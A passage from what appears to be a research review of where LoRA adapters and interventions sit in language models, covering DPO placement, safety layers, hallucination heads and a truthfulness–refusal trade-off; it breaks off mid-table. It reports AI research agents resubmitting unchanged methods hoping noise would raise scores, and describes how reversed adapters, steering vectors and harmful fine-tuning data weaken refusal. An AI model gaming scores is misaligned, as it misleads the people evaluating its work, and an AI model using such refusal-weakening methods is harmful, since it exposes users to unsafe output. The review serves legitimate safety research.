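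The selected windows and the all-layer adapters had similar losses, even though the all-layer adapters were about three times as large. The selected window's loss was 0.0028 higher for Qwen and 0.0036 higher for Llama, and both intervals included zero. Chen and colleagues call such a result "unresolved"; it does not show that the two placements are equally good.

Position therefore affected learning when the number of parameters was fixed, but the control did not fix how much each model changed. Qwen's matched adapter drifted less than half as far as its middle adapter, so it may have learned more slowly. Every run used a learning rate of 0.00001, which is low for LoRA, and lasted only about 625 steps. A higher rate might have narrowed the gap. This objection is weaker for Llama, whose two adapters drifted equally far, but the lower end of Llama's interval is close to zero.

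The intervals also cover only differences between training runs, not the choice of the 300 test prompts. Other prompts might have given a noticeably different gap.

Confining the adapter to the middle layers did reduce memory use and training time. On the same hardware, the Qwen middle adapter used 59.7 GiB of memory at its peak, compared with 77.3 GiB for the matched adapter, and each training step took 1.3 seconds instead of 1.6. This is probably because backpropagation can stop at the lowest adapted layer.

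### When judges compared the answers

Chen and colleagues then had the models answer 1,000 new prompts. Qwen3-Max scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 16 qualities and gave an overall score. DeepSeek-v4-pro and GPT-5.5 compared answers in pairs, once in each order, to guard against a preference for the first or second position.

Preference tuning improved the answers in some cases. Qwen2.5-7B's overall score was 0.15 higher with the selected adapter than without an adapter, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.21. But the differences in score between placements did not match the differences in loss.

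| Comparison | Lower held-out loss | Preferred by AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, middle against matched | Middle | Middle for DeepSeek; unresolved for the other two |
| Llama 8B, middle against matched | Middle | Matched for both pairwise judges |
| Qwen 7B, selected against all layers | Unresolved | Unresolved for all three |
| Llama 8B, selected against all layers | Unresolved | All layers for both pairwise judges |
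| Qwen 3B, middle against all layers | All layers | Unresolved for Qwen3-Max |
| Qwen 14B, middle against all layers | Unresolved | Unresolved for all three |

The second row most weakens the case for the middle layers. Llama's middle adapter had a lower loss than the matched adapter, which has the same number of parameters, yet both pairwise judges preferred the matched adapter's answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a separate benchmark, the middle adapter won 7.6% of its comparisons and the matched adapter won 6.0%. Each figure has a standard error of almost a percentage point, so this result doesn't settle the disagreement.

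Llama's answers were weak in this setup, so the judges were often choosing between two poor ones. Without an adapter, it won only 5.8% of the AlpacaEval comparisons, and it left 67 prompts unanswered.

Scores differed little between placements on IFEval, a benchmark that automatically checks whether responses follow instructions such as a required word count. Of 28 confidence intervals at the 95% level, 27 included zero, and chance alone would produce about one exception.

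Three people also compared answers from the selected and all-layer adapters, on 120 prompts per model, without knowing which was which. For Qwen, they chose the selected adapter 114 times and the all-layer adapter 146 times, with 100 ties. For Llama, the counts were 133 and 158, with 69 ties. Both results lean towards all layers, but the interval for each difference includes zero. The study was too small to check the AI judges' results on Llama, because its margin of error was about 13 percentage points and the differences in the AI judges' results were only 6 and 8 points.

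The raters read Chinese machine translations of the English prompts and answers. A translator can easily smooth over clumsy English even when told not to correct it, so the study is a poor test of fluency, where the 2025 version showed its largest effect.

### Why a lower DPO loss need not mean better answers

The loss is computed on responses already in the dataset, not on the ones the model writes for users. If training halves the probability of the preferred response and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth, the bracket in the loss becomes log 0.5 − log 0.1 = log 5, or 1.61. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.616, a larger improvement than any of these adapters achieved on average. Yet the model is now less likely to give either response. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which the loss does not measure and which could be worse than both.

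*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) shows that using fresh responses from the model does not fully solve the problem. In one example, a single prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. Raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. The starting model gives A, B and C with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%.

| Trained model | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate against starting model |
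|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 7% | 33% | 0.59 | 69% |
| Second | 56% | 43% | 1% | 0.64 | 70% |

The first model has the better loss but a slightly worse win rate. It gives the best answer a little more often, but it also gives the worst one a third of the time. The loss depends on how closely a model matches particular probability ratios between answers, while the win rate is the chance that its next answer will beat the starting model's. The mismatch is small here, but so were most of the differences between placements in *Hierarchical Alignment*.

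Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found earlier evidence of this on the same preference data, HH-RLHF. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO. Its win rate rose and then declined while the loss on held-out data was still falling. By the time the held-out loss reached its lowest point, training had reversed the model's ranking in fewer than 10% of the pairs where the original model gave the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. The loss fell mostly because the model became more confident about pairs it already ranked correctly.

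The changes in Chen and colleagues' revision were also small in absolute terms. Qwen's middle adapter raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by a factor of about 1.5 on average, which is a very slight change per token in a hundred-token response. The models also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so an answer changes only where the adapter changes which token is most probable.

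In an exploratory run on Qwen3-8B, for example, all-layer DPO lowered the loss from 0.693 to 0.679, but Qwen3-Max scored the trained model 3.26 and the original 3.31, and neither pairwise judge had a clear preference. This run used the older pipeline, so it carries less weight than the main results.

### Removing one region of a trained adapter

Chen and colleagues also took a trained all-layer adapter and turned it off in one region, which is equivalent to setting the adapter weight λ to 0 there and 1 elsewhere. The table shows the effect on held-out loss and on the overall score from Qwen3-Max. A higher loss or a negative change in score is worse. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

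| Region removed | Qwen: loss | Qwen: score | Llama: loss | Llama: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower third | −0.0006 | −0.10 | +0.0110 | −0.45* |
| Middle third | +0.0124* | 0.00 | +0.0157* | −0.03 |
| Upper third | +0.0038* | +0.07 | +0.0021 | +0.02 |
| Llama's selected window (9–19) | not applicable | not applicable | +0.0207* | −0.26* |

Removing the middle third raised the loss more than removing either of the other thirds, but had no clear effect on answer quality in either model. In Llama, removing the lower third damaged quality the most, though its effect on the loss was unclear. Someone using the loss to decide which third of this adapter to delete could therefore have chosen the lower third, the one that mattered most to quality.

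Chen and colleagues emphasize that removing Llama's selected window, layers 9–19, also lowered quality. Removing the middle third, layers 11–21, had almost no effect. The difference must come from removing layers 9 and 10, keeping layers 20 and 21, or both. Layers 9 and 10 belong to the lower third, so their removal as a cause fits the larger drop when that whole third was removed.

The reverse test kept one region and removed the rest. The middle third alone kept 77% of the all-layer adapter's improvement in loss for Qwen and 65% for Llama. The lower third kept 16% and 50%, and the upper third kept 29% and 13%. The three shares add up to more than 120% in each model, so the regions' contributions are not additive.

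This also makes the damage from removing the lower third hard to interpret. The middle and upper adapters were trained on inputs that the lower one had already changed. Removing it gives them inputs unlike those in training, and their response to these could be what spoils the answers. Chen and colleagues had already trained adapters on Llama's lower third alone for the window search. Judging those adapters' answers would show whether the lower layers improve quality by themselves or matter only because the other adapters depend on them.

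### What remains of the division of labour

The revision still calls the three blocks Local, Intermediate and Global, but the names now describe only position. Chen and colleagues say that the names do not imply an exclusive function and that the removal tests do not identify one. They recommend the middle layers as a starting point for preference tuning with a limited number of parameters, and advise checking which window works best and how it affects answers in each new setting.

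Two exploratory checks from the older pipeline also count against the original division. One used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Compared with the original Qwen2.5-7B, the model answered four more questions correctly with adapters on the lower third of its layers, five more with adapters on the middle third, and only three more with adapters on the upper third, which was supposed to improve factuality. None of these differences is distinguishable from zero.

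The other check used HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset, for training. The upper third of Qwen scored 3.05, compared with 2.88 for the middle third and 3.07 for the original model. The upper third's training loss was 0.6929, almost exactly where it began, so the adapter seems to have preserved the model's quality by learning almost nothing. Its lead over the middle third therefore probably doesn't support the 2025 result.

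Even the controlled experiments have gaps. Chen and colleagues measured the loss over three seeds but judged answers from only one, so the judges' preferences may partly reflect chance variation between runs. They adapted only attention, and the best layers for MLP adapters could be different. Every restricted adapter covered an unbroken block of layers, and they didn't compare these blocks with the same number of randomly chosen layers, a control that other researchers have since found important.

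The bigger gap for multi-objective alignment is that both versions trained every block on the same general preferences. HH-RLHF mixes helpfulness with harmlessness and does not label which pairs concern grammar, logic or factual accuracy. A direct test would train each block separately on pairs that differ in only one of these qualities, then measure all of them. If different layers did handle different objectives, the best block to train would depend on the quality, and training that block would harm the other qualities less than training another block to the same improvement in the trained quality.

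## Choosing layers by diagnosis and checking against random choice

*Hierarchical Alignment* found its best layers by training adapters in several positions and comparing the results. It takes less compute to examine the model first, find the part that seems to produce a behaviour, and train only that part. A developer who wants to preserve the behaviour can instead freeze that part and train the rest.

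To tell whether the diagnosis helped, researchers need to compare the chosen part of the model with a random part of the same size, using the same training data. A good result alone isn't enough, because training any small part may teach a new behaviour, and freezing any part may limit the damage to an old one.

### Finding the safety layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024; not the SaLoRA team) looked for the layers that let a chat model recognize harmful requests. They put 100 harmless and 100 harmful questions into the same prompt template and recorded each layer's vector for the last token. The template always ends with the same words, so this vector starts out identical for every question. Any later difference comes from how the layers process the question.

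For each layer, Li and colleagues compared the average angle between the vectors of two harmless questions with the average angle between those of a harmless and a harmful question. The two averages were nearly equal in the first few layers. Around the middle of the model, the angle between harmless and harmful questions began to grow faster, and the gap later levelled off. Base models without safety training showed no noticeable gap at any layer, so they concluded that safety training had created it.

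The gap gives only rough boundaries. To refine these, they multiplied the weights in a block of layers by a constant slightly above 1, which strengthens the block's influence, and counted how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model refused. They adjusted the ends of the block until the count peaked. Refusals of harmful questions were less useful because some of the models already refused nearly all of them.

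Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, refused 169 of the 721 questions before scaling. Multiplying the weights in layers 9–12 by 1.15 raised the count to 187. Extending the block up to layer 14 raised it to 237, but including layer 15 lowered it to 218, so layer 14 became the upper end. Extending the block down to layer 6 raised the count to 297, but including layer 5 lowered it to 189. The model's safety layers are therefore 6–14.

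This procedure finds the layers that most affect over-refusal. Strengthening a block of these layers makes the model refuse harmful requests more often too. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scaling layers 7–12 by 1.2 cut the number of harmful questions the model was inclined to answer from 29 to 9. The block influences how readily the model refuses, but scaling it doesn't help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A single adapter weight λ has the same limitation.

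The layers identified also depend on the method of diagnosis. Li and colleagues describe concurrent research that deleted layers from Llama-2-Chat, measured the loss of safety, and found an entirely different range of safety layers.

### Freezing the safety layers

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned four chat models on 1,000 harmless examples of finance and general conversation, with the safety layers frozen. They trained all the other weights rather than using LoRA, but a LoRA user can do something similar by not adding adapters to the safety layers.

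The table shows the share of 520 harmful questions that each model answered. For the "scattered neurons" runs, Li and colleagues used an earlier method to find safety-critical units and froze the same proportion of the model as in the safety-layer runs. The last two columns show an ablation in which they instead froze all the layers before or after the safety layers.

| Model and safety layers | Before training | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Scattered neurons frozen | Earlier layers frozen | Later layers frozen |
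|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 6–12 of 32 layers | 5.8% | 44.4% | 9.6% | 43.7% | 59.4% | 37.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, 6–14 of 32 | 1.4% | 10.6% | 2.9% | 12.7% | 33.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-2B, 6–11 of 18 | 3.3% | 18.3% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% |
| Phi-3-mini, 11–15 of 32 | 0.8% | 40.0% | 7.1% | 38.5% | 34.0% | 35.1% |

Freezing the safety layers preserved most of the models' safety. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test stayed within about a point of those after full fine-tuning, and overlap with reference answers was also similar.

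The controls are good evidence that the position of the frozen layers mattered. If the benefit came only from training fewer weights, freezing more layers should have protected safety better. But in Llama-3, freezing the 19 later layers left a harmful rate of 37.3%, compared with 9.6% for freezing the 7 safety layers. In Gemma, the earlier, middle and later blocks happen to have six layers each, so the comparison controls for capacity, and only freezing the middle block helped.

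The exact boundaries are less certain. Li and colleagues report that freezing only part of the safety layers gave weaker protection, but they didn't test middle blocks that extended slightly beyond the chosen range, or random sets of whole layers. They also trained Llama-3 at a learning rate of 0.0001, about 33 times the rate Coalson and Hong used to fully fine-tune a Llama-3-8B model. At a lower rate, full fine-tuning might have weakened refusal less, so freezing might have helped less.

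The protection weakened as Li and colleagues added harmful examples to the data. With 50 harmful examples among 1,000 harmless ones, freezing reduced Llama-2's harmful rate from 26.0% to 7.9%. With 200, it reduced the rate only from 93.5% to 68.3%. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later found that freezing helped against slight accidental contamination but not against deliberately harmful data.

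### Two tests against random layers

Li and colleagues used diagnosis to choose which layers to protect. Two 2026 studies used it to choose which layers to adapt, and both included randomly chosen layers as a control.

Henry (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B to schedule jobs under deadlines, resource limits and rules about job order. The model generated many answers, a program checked them, and LoRA training used only the correct ones. Probing the model's activity showed that layers 28–35 were the most active on this task, so Henry put the adapters in those layers.

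With adapters on these eight layers, the model solved an average of 39.8% of the problems over three runs (standard deviation 3.5 points). With adapters of the same rank on eight randomly chosen layers, it solved 40.7% (standard deviation 2.6 points). The loss curves and training times were also about the same. Henry concludes that placement did not matter at this scale and doesn't claim the guided selection as a contribution.

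This result rules out a large advantage but not a moderate one. With three runs of each kind, the 95% interval for the difference extends from roughly 6 points in favour of the guided layers to 8 points in favour of the random ones. Each level of difficulty also had only three to five test problems.

The diagnosis may also have been poor. Layers 28–35 are the last eight of the model's 36 layers. Activations in transformers tend to grow with depth, so a search for the most active layers may return the last ones for almost any task.

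Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, used a more direct test of importance. Using path patching, which traces influence by replacing a component's activity with its activity from another run, they had found that the important layers differ between tasks. To choose layers for a new task, they take the model before fine-tuning and find its most probable next token for each of a small set of inputs. They measure how much that token's probability changes when they set a layer's attention output to zero and, separately, its MLP output, then add the two changes. If the probability is 0.60 normally, 0.50 without attention and 0.35 without the MLP, the layer scores 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35.

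They then put adapters on the highest-scoring layers of a 36-layer model and trained it on 3,000 Chinese instruction examples. The table gives the resulting perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token), where lower is better. A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

| Layers adapted | Last layers | Random layers | Diagnosed layers | First layers |
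|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.86 | 24.62 | 21.05 | 21.06 |
| 8 | 19.79 | 19.48 | 17.11 | 17.32 |
| 12 | 15.00 | 16.42 | 12.32 | 14.06 |
| 16 | 12.03 | 11.85 | 10.31 | 11.71 |
| 28 | 8.04 | 7.30 | 6.97 | 6.55 |
| 36 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

At 12 layers, the diagnosed set had 25% lower perplexity than the random set. At 36 layers, every method selects the whole model, so there can be no advantage.

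The 25% figure probably overstates the usual benefit. At 8 and 16 layers, the advantage over random choice was only 12% and 13%, so the random set at 12 layers may have been unusually poor. Zuo and colleagues give no error ranges for this comparison, but the diagnosed layers beat the random ones at every number of layers tested up to 28, which is unlikely to be luck alone. Adapting the first layers, which requires no diagnosis, worked about as well as adapting the diagnosed ones at 4 and 8 layers and better at 28.

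### Why the two tests may disagree

The tasks required very different amounts of learning. Henry's model trained on answers it had already produced, so a small change almost anywhere may have been enough to make them more likely. Zuo and colleagues trained their model to predict text written by others, and its perplexity kept falling as they adapted more layers. The position of adapters plausibly matters more when they are too small for the task. But refusal also seems to require little capacity, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman still found a clear advantage for the middle layers, so capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

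The measures also differ in sensitivity. A schedule is scored as either right or wrong, so an adapter can improve the model's reasoning without changing the score. Perplexity reflects even small changes in token probabilities, including those that would never alter an answer. A 25% reduction in perplexity therefore can't be compared directly with a 25% difference in accuracy.

Zuo and colleagues' results depend heavily on the measure. Adapting every layer gave far better perplexity than adapting a third of them. But in a separate experiment on eight commonsense benchmarks, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 59.1% with adapters on 8 diagnosed layers and 56.9% with adapters on all 28. The other methods in that experiment also adapted every layer, so the gain could come from adapting fewer layers, regardless of which ones. Adapting eight random layers would test this.

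Neither study measured whether adapting the chosen layers changed other behaviours. A layer can be important for several tasks. In a smaller Qwen model, Zuo and colleagues found that layers 0, 1 and 2 were among the seven most important for all four datasets (Chinese instructions, English instructions, programming and dialogue). An adapter on those layers may learn one task efficiently and still affect the other three.

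### Adapting selected attention heads

Diagnosis can also identify parts of a layer. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, tried to stop LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images, from mentioning objects that aren't there. They searched the model's 1,024 attention heads for those that attended less to the image around hallucinated objects than around real ones, then disabled candidates one at a time to measure how much the probability of the hallucinated words changed. They kept the 32 heads with the largest effects, spread over 19 layers.

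They trained a rank-8 adapter with DPO, changing only the parts of the query, key and value matrices that belong to these heads. People wrote the preferred captions, and the model generated the rejected ones, which contained hallucinations.

The control was another adapter trained on the same data with the same settings, but on randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer. On 200 test images, 40.0% of its captions contained a hallucinated object, no better than without an adapter, compared with 10.0% for the adapter on the selected heads. The choice of heads therefore clearly made a difference here.

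It is less clear what the selected heads had learned. The human captions were shorter than the model's, so the training data also rewarded brevity, and a short caption has fewer chances to include a wrong object. Sandhu and colleagues tested this side effect on 400 images with three limits on caption length:

| Token limit | Model | Captions with a hallucinated object | Share of object mentions hallucinated | Average words |
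|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | No adapter | 28.0% | 10.7% | 49.5 |
| 64 | Adapter | 22.3% | 9.4% | 28.4 |
| 80 | No adapter | 36.5% | 13.8% | 60.8 |
| 80 | Adapter | 26.5% | 10.4% | 27.6 |
| 128 | No adapter | 51.3% | 17.9% | 84.2 |
| 128 | Adapter | 22.3% | 9.5% | 45.0 |

At every token limit, the adapter reduced hallucination but also made captions much shorter. The two models' captions were closest in length when the adapter had a limit of 128 tokens (averaging 45.0 words) and the original model had a limit of 64 (averaging 49.5). Their hallucination rates were then 22.3% and 28.0%, a gap of about 6 points, compared with 29 points when both had a limit of 128. Most of the apparent improvement at 128 tokens may therefore come from shorter captions.

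Even this comparison needs caution, because the adapter's results aren't very consistent. Its hallucination rate fell from 26.5% to 22.3% when the limit rose from 80 to 128, but if the model always picks the most probable next token, a higher limit can only add words to a caption and can't remove a hallucinated object. Its 10.0% rate on the 200 control images is also too far below these figures to be explained by chance alone. Something else probably differed between the runs.

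Sandhu and colleagues also added a controller that makes object words less likely when the selected heads pay little attention to the image. It works by lowering the score of every object word by

10 × (0.08 − g),

where g is the share of those heads' attention on the image. The penalty applies only when g is below 0.08. At g = 0.03, for example, it is 0.5, which cuts the odds of an object word relative to other words by about 40%.

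With the controller, the adapter's hallucination rate fell further, from 26.5% to 23.0% in the main test. Its captions averaged 29.6 words, compared with 61.1 for the original model, and mentioned 70% of real objects, down from 78%. Sandhu and colleagues therefore describe the model as more conservative, rather than generally better at captioning.

The random-head control shows that the data alone doesn't explain the change, but not whether the change came from better perception or shorter captions. Sandhu and colleagues gave no caption lengths for that test. If the random-head adapter's captions stayed long, the selected heads might just be better places to teach a model to stop early. The researchers acknowledge that the study lacks a comparison of captions matched for length and a comparison with adapters that cover every head.

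### When a search chooses the method

An automated search can choose the placement, data and loss together. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. One task was to stop Gemma-2-2B from saying things under pressure that it "knows" to be false, which they call deception. Five agents worked in parallel, proposing methods, training the model for about 30 minutes each time and comparing scores.

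A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark got zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced performance on knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following tests. The best method for deception also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw, in multi-turn conversations, and on a model 4.5 times as large.

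These results show that the complete method generalizes, but not which part of it was responsible. The agents could use any intervention, including an adapter confined to the attention matrices. If an attention-only adapter performed best, the search would have selected its position along with its data, loss and training settings. Moving the adapter to the MLPs, with the same data and number of parameters, would show whether placing it in attention mattered. In their main ablations, Chen and colleagues instead removed parts of the agents' working environment, such as their shared forum. They also restricted the data or the loss in one run, and concluded that the loss mattered more.

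The reported score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy results, so it is probably somewhat too high. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were unchanged methods that the agents had resubmitted in the hope that noise would raise the score.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on ten alignment failures at once. It could change only the training data, so placement could not have caused any improvement. They rejected any solution that made one of the ten failures significantly worse, because fixing one can aggravate another. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an alignment audit covering the same ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

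## Training for truthfulness and weakening refusal

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that making a chat model answer factual questions more truthfully also made it comply with more harmful requests. They attribute this to attention heads that contribute to both refusal and hallucination, which here means giving a false answer despite having access to the correct one.

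### Running an adapter in reverse

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter on the MLP down-projection of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They paired questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with incorrect answers, so the adapter learned to make the model less truthful. They then applied the adapter with a negative weight λ to push the model toward truthfulness.

A negative λ reverses the adapter's shift for every input, whether the input comes from a trivia question or a harmful request. For the same input, λ = −5 also makes the shift five times as large as the learned one.

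The last two columns below give the share of harmful prompts that the model answered unsafely, according to an automatic moderation model.

| Adapter weight λ | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench, unsafe | StrongREJECT, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 (no adapter) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
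| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Most of the gain in truthfulness came at settings where refusal had largely broken down. At λ = −2, accuracy was only 1.2 points above the original model's, and refusal was nearly intact. Between −2 and −4, accuracy rose by another 7.4 points, while the share of unsafe responses on AdvBench rose from 2.2% to 68.7%. Even then, the model got about three quarters of the truthfulness questions wrong.

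The accuracy gain is a little uncertain. Mahmoud and colleagues report testing on held-out questions, but an appendix lists 800 held-out samples, and the whole benchmark has only 817 questions. Unless they counted some questions more than once, either they trained on 17 questions or the training and held-out sets overlapped. A reversed adapter would do well on questions it was trained on just by making those particular wrong answers less likely.

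Methods other than LoRA can also weaken refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues tested inference-time intervention (ITI), which shifts the activations of selected attention heads towards truthful answers as the model runs, and TruthX, which shifts the model's activations along a "truthful" direction learned by a separate network. Both methods made the same Llama model more accurate on TruthfulQA but also more compliant with harmful requests. With ITI, the Llama-2 chat models answered 26.0% (7B), 8.9% (13B) and 20.6% (70B) of AdvBench prompts unsafely. Li and colleagues, who developed SaLoRA, measured 0.0% for the unmodified 7B and 13B models on their own AdvBench sample.

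### How they identified the heads

To find hallucination heads, Mahmoud and colleagues scored each head using TruthfulQA questions. Each question had one right and one wrong option, and the model was asked to answer with the letter A or B.

1. Record the log-probability of the right answer and of the wrong answer.
2. Set the head's output to zero while the model processes the answer, and record both again.
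3. Compute how far each log-probability fell: I_right and I_wrong.
4. Take the difference, C = I_wrong − I_right.

A positive C means the head raises the odds of the wrong answer over the right one. Suppose removing a head lowers the probability of the wrong answer from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises that of the right one from 0.6 to 0.8. Then I_wrong = log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69, I_right = log(0.6/0.8) = −0.29, and C = 0.98. The head had been multiplying the odds of the wrong answer by e^0.98, about 2.7.

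For refusal heads, they used 157 StrongREJECT prompts, with a refusal and a harmful answer as the two options. They obtained the harmful answers by manipulating the model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activity on harmful and harmless prompts.

In the reversed-adapter version, hallucination heads, which were most active in the middle and later layers, had less influence than in the original model, and some heads that supported correct answers had more. Refusal heads also lost influence, while the other heads in the refusal test largely kept theirs. The adapter sits in the MLP, so it did not alter any head's weights. It changed the input to later heads and the way later layers use the heads' output.

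Mahmoud and colleagues report a "notable overlap" between hallucination heads and refusal heads in the original model, and argue that damping the shared heads makes the model more truthful and less likely to refuse. But they don't report how many heads are in each set or how many are in both, only that they selected the top 20 shared heads for a further test. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so two sets of 143 heads chosen at random would share 20 on average.

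The multiple-choice format could also produce an overlap between the two kinds of head. A head that only passes the model's preferred letter to the output would support the wrong answer on questions the model gets wrong, and refusal on requests it refuses. It would count as both kinds even though it has nothing to do with facts or safety. Scoring the heads on full written answers would rule this out.

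The choice of refusal prompts is also a problem, because the model had already answered all 157 of them harmfully under the LoRA intervention. The influence of refusal heads on those prompts was almost bound to fall, whatever the cause.

### What the ablation adds

Mahmoud and colleagues next patched out the activity of the 20 shared heads in the original model, without the adapter, which increased the relative contribution of non-refusal heads. Harmful compliance rose significantly on both benchmarks. This shows that disturbing these heads is enough to weaken refusal.

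However, the ablation tests only half of the proposed mechanism. If the same heads also cause hallucination, patching them out should raise accuracy on TruthfulQA, but the results cover only harmful compliance. The ablation also lacks a comparison with 20 random heads, so the damage might come from losing any 20 heads.

*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) includes that control in its study of models that can answer with or without written reasoning, and found that removing refusal heads weakened refusal more than removing random heads did. This makes it plausible that the heads Mahmoud and colleagues identified also affect refusal more than random heads do. But its most influential refusal heads were in the lower layers, while Mahmoud and colleagues found most of the hallucination heads elsewhere. This is only mild evidence against an overlap between refusal and hallucination heads, because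 the two studies used different models and different ways of finding heads.

A more direct test would leave the reversed adapter on and restore the 20 heads to their original activity. If shared heads explain the trade-off, refusal should return and the gain in truthfulness should shrink. If refusal returns but the model stays truthful, the heads matter for refusal but not for hallucination.

### A general loss of caution

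A large enough change to a model's activity might weaken refusal whatever its purpose. The λ results can't rule this out, because the only positive weight in the table is +1, and neither +1 nor −1 had much effect on refusal. If λ = +5 made the model less truthful but also made it comply, the size of the change would explain the compliance better than its direction. An untrained adapter of the same size would be another useful control.

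There is a good deal of evidence that steering vectors can weaken refusal even when they aren't aimed at it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which even random vectors could do so. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14B Qwen model towards "self-awareness", which has no obvious connection to hallucination heads, raised harmful compliance from 4% to 42%.

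*Steering Externalities* (2026) proposes a simpler mechanism, in which steering for harmless purposes makes the usual opening words of a refusal less likely. Some sample answers from the reversed adapter fit this. One begins "I'm't excited to talk" and another "I'm'd be happy", so the adapter was disrupting the first few words, where a refusal normally starts.

The paper's example of the trade-off also looks more like lost caution than improved truthfulness. The original model refuses to answer a question about race and crime, while the model trained for truthfulness gives official-sounding rates for six groups. Four of the six figures contain the digits 444, so they were probably made up.

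Shared components might still partly explain why refusal weakens, but overlap has predicted side effects poorly elsewhere. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the effect. The study compared directions rather than heads, but its results are a reason not to infer the cause of a side effect from overlap alone.

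### Other data and other models

Some other ways of reducing hallucination have instead improved safety. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six Mistral, Gemma and Llama models and found a small set of MLP neurons whose activity predicted wrong answers to trivia questions. Damping these neurons generally reduced harmful compliance, and amplifying them increased it. The researchers suggest that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the answer is false or harmful. If so, truthfulness and refusal should improve together.

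Differences in the interventions and the tests might explain the disagreement. Damping can at most switch a neuron off, whereas λ = −5 pushes the model far outside the conditions it was trained under. Trivia questions test whether the model can recall a fact, while TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats a popular misconception. The relevant components may also change with the questions. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) retested the neuron method on three question sets and found no neuron that the method selected for all three.

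*From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which inspired Mahmoud and colleagues, also found the two goals aligned. In two models that process images as well as text, methods for reducing hallucination could lower the success rate of jailbreaks, and defenses against jailbreaks could reduce hallucination.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) got mixed results on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used questions about Wikipedia facts and about passages supplied in the prompt, rather than TruthfulQA. Steering that reduced hallucination generally had small side effects. In their standard setting, they discarded any intervention that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary prompts by more than a fixed amount. In one setting without this limit, Llama-3.1-8B partly lost its refusals, became more biased and did worse on moral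 judgments. This broad decline is more consistent with a general disruption of the model than with a specific link between hallucination and refusal.

The form of the correct answer probably also matters. Some truthfulness training teaches a model to express uncertainty or decline when it doesn't know. According to *Conflict-Aware Adaptive Alignment for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, this often makes the model less helpful, so such training is more likely to cause too much refusal than too little. Learning to decline on one kind of error may not generalize to another. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a model that had learned to decline on one kind of hallucination declined on only 28% of another kind.

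The trade-off therefore looks real for strong interventions that target TruthfulQA in Llama chat models, but making models more truthful doesn't always weaken refusal.

### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning on a harmless task also dampens hallucination heads and so weakens refusal as a by-product. To prevent this, they block weight updates along directions associated with refusal.

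To find those directions, they train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They run the shared heads' activity through it and identify the features that matter most for about 200 refusals of harmful prompts and for 500 wrong answers to commonsense questions. They discard any feature on both lists. They then use an orthonormal basis for the remaining refusal features as U in orthogonal gradient projection, g′ = g − UUᵀg, instead of gradients on protected examples.

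The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The model was trained both without harmful examples and with harmful examples as 10% of the data. The adapters had rank 8 and were applied to the query and value matrices. "Random features" is a control that protects 100 randomly chosen features per layer.

| Method | Clean data: accuracy | AdvBench, unsafe | StrongREJECT, unsafe | With harmful data: accuracy | AdvBench, unsafe | StrongREJECT, unsafe |
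|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% | | | |
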